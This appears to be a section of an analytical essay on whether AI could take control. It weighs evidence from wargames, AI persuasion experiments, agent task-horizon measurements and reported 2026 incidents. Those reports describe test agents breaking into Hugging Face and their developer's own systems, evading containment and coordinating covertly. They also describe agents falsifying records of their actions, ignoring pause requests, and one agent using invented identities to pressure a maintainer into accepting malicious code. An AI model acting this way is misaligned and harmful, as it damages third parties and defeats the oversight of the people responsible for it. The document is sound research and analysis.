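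Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns that recurred across games. Several teams often reached the final stage at the same time, so there was no single winner. Companies typically sided with their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Stealing AI models or the methods behind them was one of the most common events. Governments made policy slowly, usually in reaction to events. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often deceived each other about keeping them.

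Much of this favours the resistance view. Secrets leaked, contrary to Kokotajlo's suggestion that a leading project could hoard its discoveries. Rivals also attacked before the leader could use its advantage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

But the facilitators strongly influenced these results. They decided how safe a new AI system was and whether players' actions succeeded, such as a government's attempt to nationalise a company. All three had helped design the game, and acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. The rules also divided AI research into fixed levels, so a sudden jump of the kind Bostrom describes could happen only if the rules or the facilitator allowed it.

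The list of patterns also comes from the facilitators' recollections, which they compared in a group discussion. They had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

### A fleet sunk and refloated

Umpires can determine the result of an exercise even when both sides have familiar weapons. In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise that cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the exercise's purpose as assessing "Rapid Decisive Operations", a concept for winning wars quickly using better information and technology.

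*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) uses interviews and the official report to describe an exercise set in 2007. The Blue team, 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, played American forces. The Red team, 90 people under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played an unnamed country resembling Iraq or Iran. Blue sent Red an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an invasion to follow, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying planes under radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives rammed the fleet. They sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

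General Buck Kernan, who was in charge of the exercise, had the umpires refloat the fleet. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. The umpires then told Red to put its air defences out in the open and not to shoot at the aircraft carrying the troops. They also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. Blue went on to achieve most of its objectives. According to the official report, which Zenko quotes, "the end state was scripted".

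The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request to declassify Van Riper's own report, and then released only part of it (National Security Archive, 2024). In the report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) writes that the umpires counted only four ships as destroyed so that Blue could continue. Blue also fired 67 more interceptor missiles than the Navy could have had by then. When Blue couldn't gather enough troops to capture four islands, the umpires had Red surrender two of them. Blue couldn't find the Red commander in the simulation either, so the umpires scripted his location every day until his planned death.

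Other errors favoured Blue, but the software also wrongly prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When a retired naval officer corrected for this, his estimate of Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

Zenko warns that most accounts of the exercise give only Van Riper's side. Van Riper already distrusted the new concepts and set out to show their weaknesses. Bell said the loss of his fleet had taught everyone a great lesson, and Blue used what it had learned to fend off later attacks. General Peter Pace, then the second most senior officer in the US military, insisted that nobody had rigged the exercise.

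The opening attack gives the resistance view some support, because a weaker force using simple methods beat one with much better technology. Van Riper sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal pilots with lights. Exercise staff had assumed that once Blue destroyed his communications hubs, he would switch to phones that Blue could intercept.

But Blue's advantage was in equipment, and its planners were no more intelligent than Van Riper. The official report attributes Blue's early losses largely to its use of well-known American tactics, a mistake a superintelligent commander would be less likely to make. Blue's eventual victory is not evidence for the conversion view, because the umpires had arranged it.

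The umpires in 2002 could start from what was known about ships, missiles and radar, but nobody has comparable information about what a superintelligent actor could invent. If a player says that the AI has found every enemy submarine, an umpire who agrees with Aschenbrenner may allow it, and one who agrees with Weisiger may not. The exercises are also limited by the person playing the AI, who can't reliably think of the moves that a far more intelligent opponent would make.

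### An AI system plays Russia

When an AI system chooses its own moves in an exercise, no person has to imagine them. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise of this kind that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. OpenAI already had more capable models by then.

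The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in waters near Svalbard where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The AI received the same information about the crisis as the NATO players. Its instructions were to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of different Russian institutions and the risk of escalation before choosing its actions each turn. A gamemaster checked the actions for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them. The NATO players had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act.

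When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor and began undersea operations that Russia could deny. This divided the NATO players. Some wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument.

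The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found this mixture of legal claims, secret operations and military pressure realistic, but they found the AI's Russia too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, and its government worked without delays, corruption or misleading reports from below. It didn't always seem to be working towards a particular outcome, and sometimes it seemed to increase the pressure whatever NATO did.

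The AI also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. It claimed a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out.

Wolfe thinks the AI's restraint came partly from its instructions, which penalised escalation, whereas Payne's rules rewarded escalation. So designers can influence the result even when the AI chooses each move.

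The division among the NATO players slightly supports the conversion view, because even an outdated model could make it harder for experienced allies to agree. But a person playing Russia might have divided them just as well, and the exercise did not compare the AI with a human player. The experts also judged whether the AI behaved like Russia, not whether its moves would have worked. For example, the AI presented its undersea operations as untraceable, but no real navy tried to trace them.

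## Experiments on AI persuasion

In persuasion experiments, researchers measure people's opinions before and after a conversation with an AI system, so, unlike in Wolfe's exercise, nobody has to guess whether the system's moves work. If an AI system could talk people into anything, it or its owner could get compliance without using force.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They published their plans before collecting the data. Six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, competed against 295 human persuaders.

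In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

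| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
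| AI | Instructions to argue with information | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they earned more the closer they came to matching the AI. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

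These are large differences, but the experiments favored the AI in some ways. All the conversations were written and between strangers, but canvassers normally work face to face. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, which also prevented the human persuaders from using prepared answers.

### Quantity more than quality

The AI models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by making changes for both the models and the debaters.

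First, they coached 43 of the debaters. A tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

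Then the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and message length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI also kept people talking for longer, 6.4 exchanges to the debaters' 4.7, so it probably wrote more in total to get the same result. Per word, then, the best human persuaders were probably at least as persuasive as the AI.

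These models won by saying much more in the same time, not by finding an irresistible argument that champion debaters had missed. This limits how much the result can show about a superintelligent advantage, which would presumably include better arguments as well as more of them. But any AI system has an advantage in quantity over any person, even without superintelligence.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims matters most. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But the slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, and the coached debaters were just as persuasive with only four or five (estimated from the reported increase), so something else they did must have worked.

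*Just the Facts* (2026), which tested AI conversations about conspiracy theories, provides better evidence that facts matter. An AI told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse than the standard version. An AI told only to supply relevant facts, not to persuade, did about as well as the standard version and lowered belief in the theories by 11.6 points.

### What makes a model more persuasive

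An earlier study by some of the same researchers helps show whether AI will keep getting more persuasive as it improves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. It compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in points |
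|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from its main collection of text. To choose replies, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 candidates would persuade the person most.

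Tailoring messages mattered less than many people had feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

If a tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, each extra point takes about four times as much computing power as the last. This fits the resistance view's prediction that returns to greater ability should diminish. But the estimate covers only size, and a superintelligent system would differ from GPT-4o in other ways too. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training they had tested would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

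Picking the best replies also made a small model that anyone can download as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A lead in persuasion may be hard to keep, since rivals don't need the largest model to catch up.

The more persuasive models were usually less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model told to make up information made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because a model trying to produce as many supporting facts as possible runs out of true ones.

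Accuracy matters for control because people are bad at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, participants' suspicion that the other side had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how many of its claims were inaccurate.

### From opinions to actions

Changing what people think doesn't necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to put their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

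The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The researchers found no correlation between an approach's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one.

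The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mostly among people who didn't. Getting sympathisers to act is useful to a political movement, and in some countries it might be enough to produce large street protests. But an actor seeking control needs cooperation from people who would otherwise refuse.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants from the debater and canvasser experiments again. Among the 2,782 who had discussed policies and replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children got another £1 and another chance to give some of it away, and neither the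 AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up.

More of the effect remained at shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would have been left after five months, so the part that lasts beyond the first few weeks seems to fade more slowly.

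Moral judgements might be more stable than views on policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks. But the study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant (*p* = 0.043) after two outliers were removed.

An actor who relied on persuasion to keep control would therefore have to keep persuading people. AI makes that easier than ever, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. It is unknown whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect or become less persuasive, and this matters more for control than the size of the effect of the first one.

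### When people are warned or hear the other side

In most of these experiments, nobody argued back on behalf of the other side. In politics and war, somebody usually would.

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, held 100 written debates between Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors. The AI's lead over champions was much larger in one-sided conversations, but most of the models in those conversations were newer than Llama, so the closer result may reflect a weaker model rather than the opponents' chance to reply.

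*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to a test with AI on both sides. In it, 59% of the people who talked to chatbots that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to chatbots with a balance of views. This suggests that opposing arguments partly cancel out. But only 83 people took part, and 33% changed their opinion even when the chatbots agreed with them, so some of the changes weren't caused by hearing opposing arguments.

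Warnings may help less than Weisiger expects, although the Diplomacy players who distrusted Cicero are some evidence for his view. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not make it detectably less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an intention to persuade reduces persuasion, but that the estimated effect of a label is small. Neither experiment told people that the AI belonged to an enemy, which is the warning Weisiger has in mind.

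### AI in real campaigns

Unlike voters, participants in experiments get paid to read long messages about politics. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI system text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%. Taylor won easily, but nobody seems to have measured whether the texts made any difference. If the conversations had changed the votes of one in ten people who replied, the campaign would have gained about 1,000 votes.

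NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that, according to a company selling a similar service, 5% to 10% of people answer its texts and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. Even by the company's own figures, at most 2% of the people it contacts have a conversation as long as those in the experiments. A Cleveland voter who gets up to five political texts a day told NPR that they make her extremely annoyed.

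Larger campaigns without AI also show how hard it is to change minds outside a survey. Kousser and colleagues chose about 148,000 voters around Houston whom a computer model had identified as conservatives likely to distrust elections. Half of them received videos, texts, television advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. The campaign did not increase their trust, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. But these messages could not answer a voter's objections, and in the 2025 study a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

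### From persuasion to control

None of the experiments contradicts Weisiger's claim that no message, however well worded, would make people act against their core interests. Participants signed petitions, gave away part of a pound they had just received, and changed their opinions about policies that few of them would have fought over.

The experiments do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interest, either. In written conversations, AI has beaten trained humans at changing opinions on policy and at raising small donations, but few people would say that giving some pennies to a children's charity was against their interest. Still, for the prediction to hold in written conversations, large sacrifices would have to be different in kind from small ones.

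Some evidence suggests that people are harder to persuade on matters they care about more, so a soldier's loyalty would presumably be harder to change than a vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI systems argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. According to AEI, an American think tank, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times as much as a typical political advertisement. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* notes that the effect reached double digits when the same researchers tested a state ballot measure in Massachusetts. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an exploratory study of 336 people, suggests that those with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them.

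Even if Weisiger is right, AI could still get people to do things that harm them, because a message can change what people believe without changing their interests. An officer who would never choose to abandon a city might leave it if he believed his own government had ordered him to. The participants' failure to notice false claims makes this more worrying. But they had little reason to check what they read, whereas an officer who received such an order would have good reason to call headquarters. The danger would be greatest if the AI system could also interfere with the call.

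A second reply to Weisiger is that control may require persuading only a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with harmful goals could influence the people who audit it. How much persuasion helps would then depend on how many people have to agree. Suppose an AI system has a 48% chance of persuading any one official, the rate at which AI won over opponents in the policy experiments, and a skilled human has a 30% chance. If any one of five officials can grant what the persuader wants, the AI succeeds 96% of the time and the human 83%. If all five have to agree, the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time and the human 0.2%.

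These figures are far too high for anyone being asked to commit treason, and the calculation assumes that the officials decide independently. Colleagues usually talk to each other, so one suspicious official could warn the rest, or one who was persuaded could win over the others. But the calculation shows why modest persuasive ability could be dangerous where one person has sole control, and why requiring several people to approve a dangerous action is a good defence.

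A third reply is that a shift of one or two points can decide a close election, and AI could plausibly produce that shift if it reached enough voters. The winner would get a great deal of power over taxes, courts and the armed forces, but only for a few years and within the law.

The losing side could also use AI to win the majority back. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two rival elites who can both shape public opinion cheaply. Each benefits from an almost evenly split public, because a little persuasion is then enough to change the majority. But this also makes it easy for the other side to take the majority back. To keep control, the winner would have to stop its rivals from persuading people, for example by taking over the media or banning their AI systems.

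The companies that supply the AI might gain more than either campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both campaigns depend on the same few models, these companies could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A campaign they turned away would need another model nearly as good. In 2025, it could have used the small downloadable model that matched GPT-4o.

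## Long tasks and attacks on defended networks

An AI system could rarely gain control through talk alone. It would also have to carry out long plans and break into defended computers. Researchers test both abilities in *agents*, which are AI systems that use a computer and take many actions in a row without a person directing each one. In July 2026, agents being tested broke into two real companies' systems, though neither break-in lasted.

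### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and times them. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

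*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the pace may have increased in 2024, with horizons doubling every four months. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, so they can't measure how far beyond that the best agents could go.

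*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

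A long plan also needs a much higher chance of success on each task than 50%. Suppose a plan has ten tasks, each at the agent's 50% horizon, and all ten must succeed. With one try at each task, the plan works about once in a thousand attempts, but with ten tries at each it works 99% of the time, if every try has an independent 50% chance.

Real agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so their failures aren't independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent can't do a third of these tasks however often it tries, a plan that requires ten tasks chosen at random from this set has less than a 2% chance of working. The agent would do better if it could recognise the impossible tasks and find a way around them.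 An opponent makes this harder, because a failed attempt may reveal the plan and the agent may not get a second try.

### Why a long horizon is not control

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. Nobody hides information from the agent, undoes its work or changes the goal halfway through. A long horizon therefore shows that an agent can carry out a plan when nobody is trying to stop it. An actor seeking control would need this ability but would also need to cope with opponents.

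Agents do worse on less tidy work, even without an opponent. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In the November update, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America gives a likely reason. Developers can train models most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Training them to choose a research direction is harder because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

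Most of a ruler's work is more like choosing a research direction than writing code. A government may not learn for years whether a concession brought peace or encouraged another demand, while someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. This may be why AI agents have become good at intrusion while their judgement lags.

For messier work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help.

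| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these tasks, the 50% horizon in October was probably no more than about four hours, much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured in May for an older model from another company. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

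In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in real work, and that the gap between forecasts and performance is growing. He points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

The gap arises partly because METR and OpenAI measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to the project, and says that someone who already knew the work would be faster. OpenAI presumably had its own experienced researchers in mind, so four hours of work at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors far longer. Naam's data are still a good reason not to read METR's figures as the length of real projects that AI can take over. The data give less support to the idea that progress is levelling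 off, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

### A simulated network with no defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on simulated computer networks. One test is a 32-step attack, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version completed in 6 of 10. Both results are impressive, because getting stuck on any one step stops the attack. But ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time.

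The network had no active defenders to look for the intruder, cut off its access or repair the flaws it had used, so the test measured how well an agent can get through a network but not whether it could stay there. A real defender who noticed just one of the 32 steps would have a chance of stopping the rest.

### Three intrusions in July 2026

The events of July 2026 involved real defenders. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into OpenAI's own research computers. Later that month, agents that AISI was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Both sets of tests were run with the developers' usual filters against cyberattacks turned off, to show the models' full ability.

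The table draws on the organisations' own accounts: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that came with it, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Target | Access gained | Who noticed | How it ended | What the agents still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 servers and reached administrator level in part of the network | Hugging Face, with AI-assisted monitoring | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | No known access, but they had copied four private code collections and some data |
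| OpenAI's research computers, 26 June–20 July | Administrator access to an internal software service, and later to a research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | OpenAI removed the agents' accounts and began shutting down the models on 20 July | No known access |
| A public software project, 25–28 July | None, because the project's maintainer refused the code | The maintainer, and then AISI's monitoring on 28 July | AISI stopped all the tests within an hour of its alert | Accounts and files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which AISI and GitHub then removed |

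### What the agents at OpenAI were after

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent attacks software and retrieves a hidden string of characters as proof of success. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

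Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

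The OpenAI agent mostly ignored everything else on Hugging Face's servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agent reached was five datasets that seem connected to this kind of test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's later technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

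This makes the incident poor evidence about what agents could hold on to if they tried. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish. The remaining agents had found nothing useful about the scoring, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. So when Hugging Face cut off access the next day, most of the agents had already stopped and the rest probably had less reason to continue.

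Wijk and colleagues spent only six days investigating at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

### How long the defenders took

OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. This happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

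OpenAI was slower to understand what was happening on its own computers. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and later that month one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the messages, along with forbidden internet access. An alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings.

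OpenAI's first repair also failed. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service, so it took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new routes to the internet and to each other. KataGo's developer likewise saw a first repair fail against the ring attack in Go.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. A third alert that day led OpenAI to investigate fully. By the time it had dealt with the intrusion, it had removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of models responsible, but then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

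These agents came closer to lasting control of a system than those at Hugging Face did. They or similar agents had some form of unauthorised access for much of the period from late May to 20 July, and they recovered from one attempt to remove them. However, they ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could end the intrusion by switching them off. The officials in RAND's exercise had no similar way to stop the agents they faced, which had already spread around the world.

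### Not knowing who attacked

The players in RAND's exercise also didn't know at first who had attacked them. This kind of confusion can last for days, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it didn't know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

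The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing their findings. OpenAI had found credentials among its agents' files that Hugging Face already knew were stolen. A hostile government would not have volunteered this information, and an AI system acting for itself would have tried to hide it. Schneier writes that the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

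### A maintainer who said no

AISI's incident involved an attempt to win a person's cooperation. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

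In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it on an isolated system made for examining dangerous software.

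This is one of the few cases in which an AI system tried to persuade someone to do something that would have caused real harm. The result fits Weisiger's expectation that people will resist, but the maintainer's refusal had little to do with core interests. Maintainers routinely check code from strangers, a habit that the participants in the persuasion experiments lacked. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often the attempt would work. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

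AISI's technical report, which the programmer Willison quotes, says it is uncertain to what extent the agent recognised that these people were real. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, but others behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

### Agents that recruit other agents

The agents had more success with other AI systems than with people. One OpenAI agent, which named itself PHASEONE, gave out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that took them on passed parts of the work to others. Some agents looked for others that had little time left and pressed them to join experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several goals this way that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

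To help the group, agents also did things they recognised as wrong. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined the attack, even though agents realised it was unethical and outside their task. In AISI's tests, too, one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

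This gives the conversion view some support that the experiments on people do not. An actor that needs thousands of helpers might not have to persuade any people if it can recruit AI systems that already run factories, offices or weapons. A METR time horizon would understate what such a group could do, because it measures what one agent can do alone.

The OpenAI agents were unusually easy to recruit, however. They mostly ran on the same model, and many had the same goal because they had the same kind of impossible task. An AI system working for a rival would have less reason to help. Even these agents interfered with each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause. Human armies and companies have similar problems, so poor coordination might slow a larger group without stopping it.

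### Access without lasting control

On the conversion view, it matters that systems well short of superintelligence got this far. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and OpenAI twice failed to see what an alert meant. More capable agents would presumably make fewer mistakes and attract less attention. Agents in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined had already falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests meant for fooling the scoring program. A defender who can't trust the record may not know that an attack is happening.

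Supporters of the resistance view can point out that the agents lost what they had gained within days or weeks. Access to a computer is often a poor basis for control, because its owner can change the passwords, repair the flaw and rebuild the machine, as Hugging Face did. To keep access, an intruder has to find new ways in faster than the owner closes the old ones, without prompting the owner to switch everything off. Controlling people would take still more. The agents never made a demand, so nobody had to decide whether to give in to one.

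The incidents also do little to test Weisiger's claim that no intelligence can reliably get into a computer with no outside connection. OpenAI's test computers were indirectly connected to the internet through an internal service that agents could reach. But OpenAI had believed its controls would contain the agents, which suggests that isolated systems may be rarer than their owners think.

The agents also did not have a large lead over the defenders. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. This kind of help might have been much less useful if the attacker had been years ahead.

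The break-ins are modest evidence for the conversion view. On both views, capable agents will get into some poorly watched systems, but break-ins this early are somewhat more likely on the conversion view. If their probability were 0.9 on the conversion view and 0.75 on the resistance view, they would raise belief in the conversion view from 50% to about 55%, before allowing for the differences between a software company and a state. The agents' failure to keep their access should barely change that figure, because agents that were not trying to stay would probably have lost it on either view.

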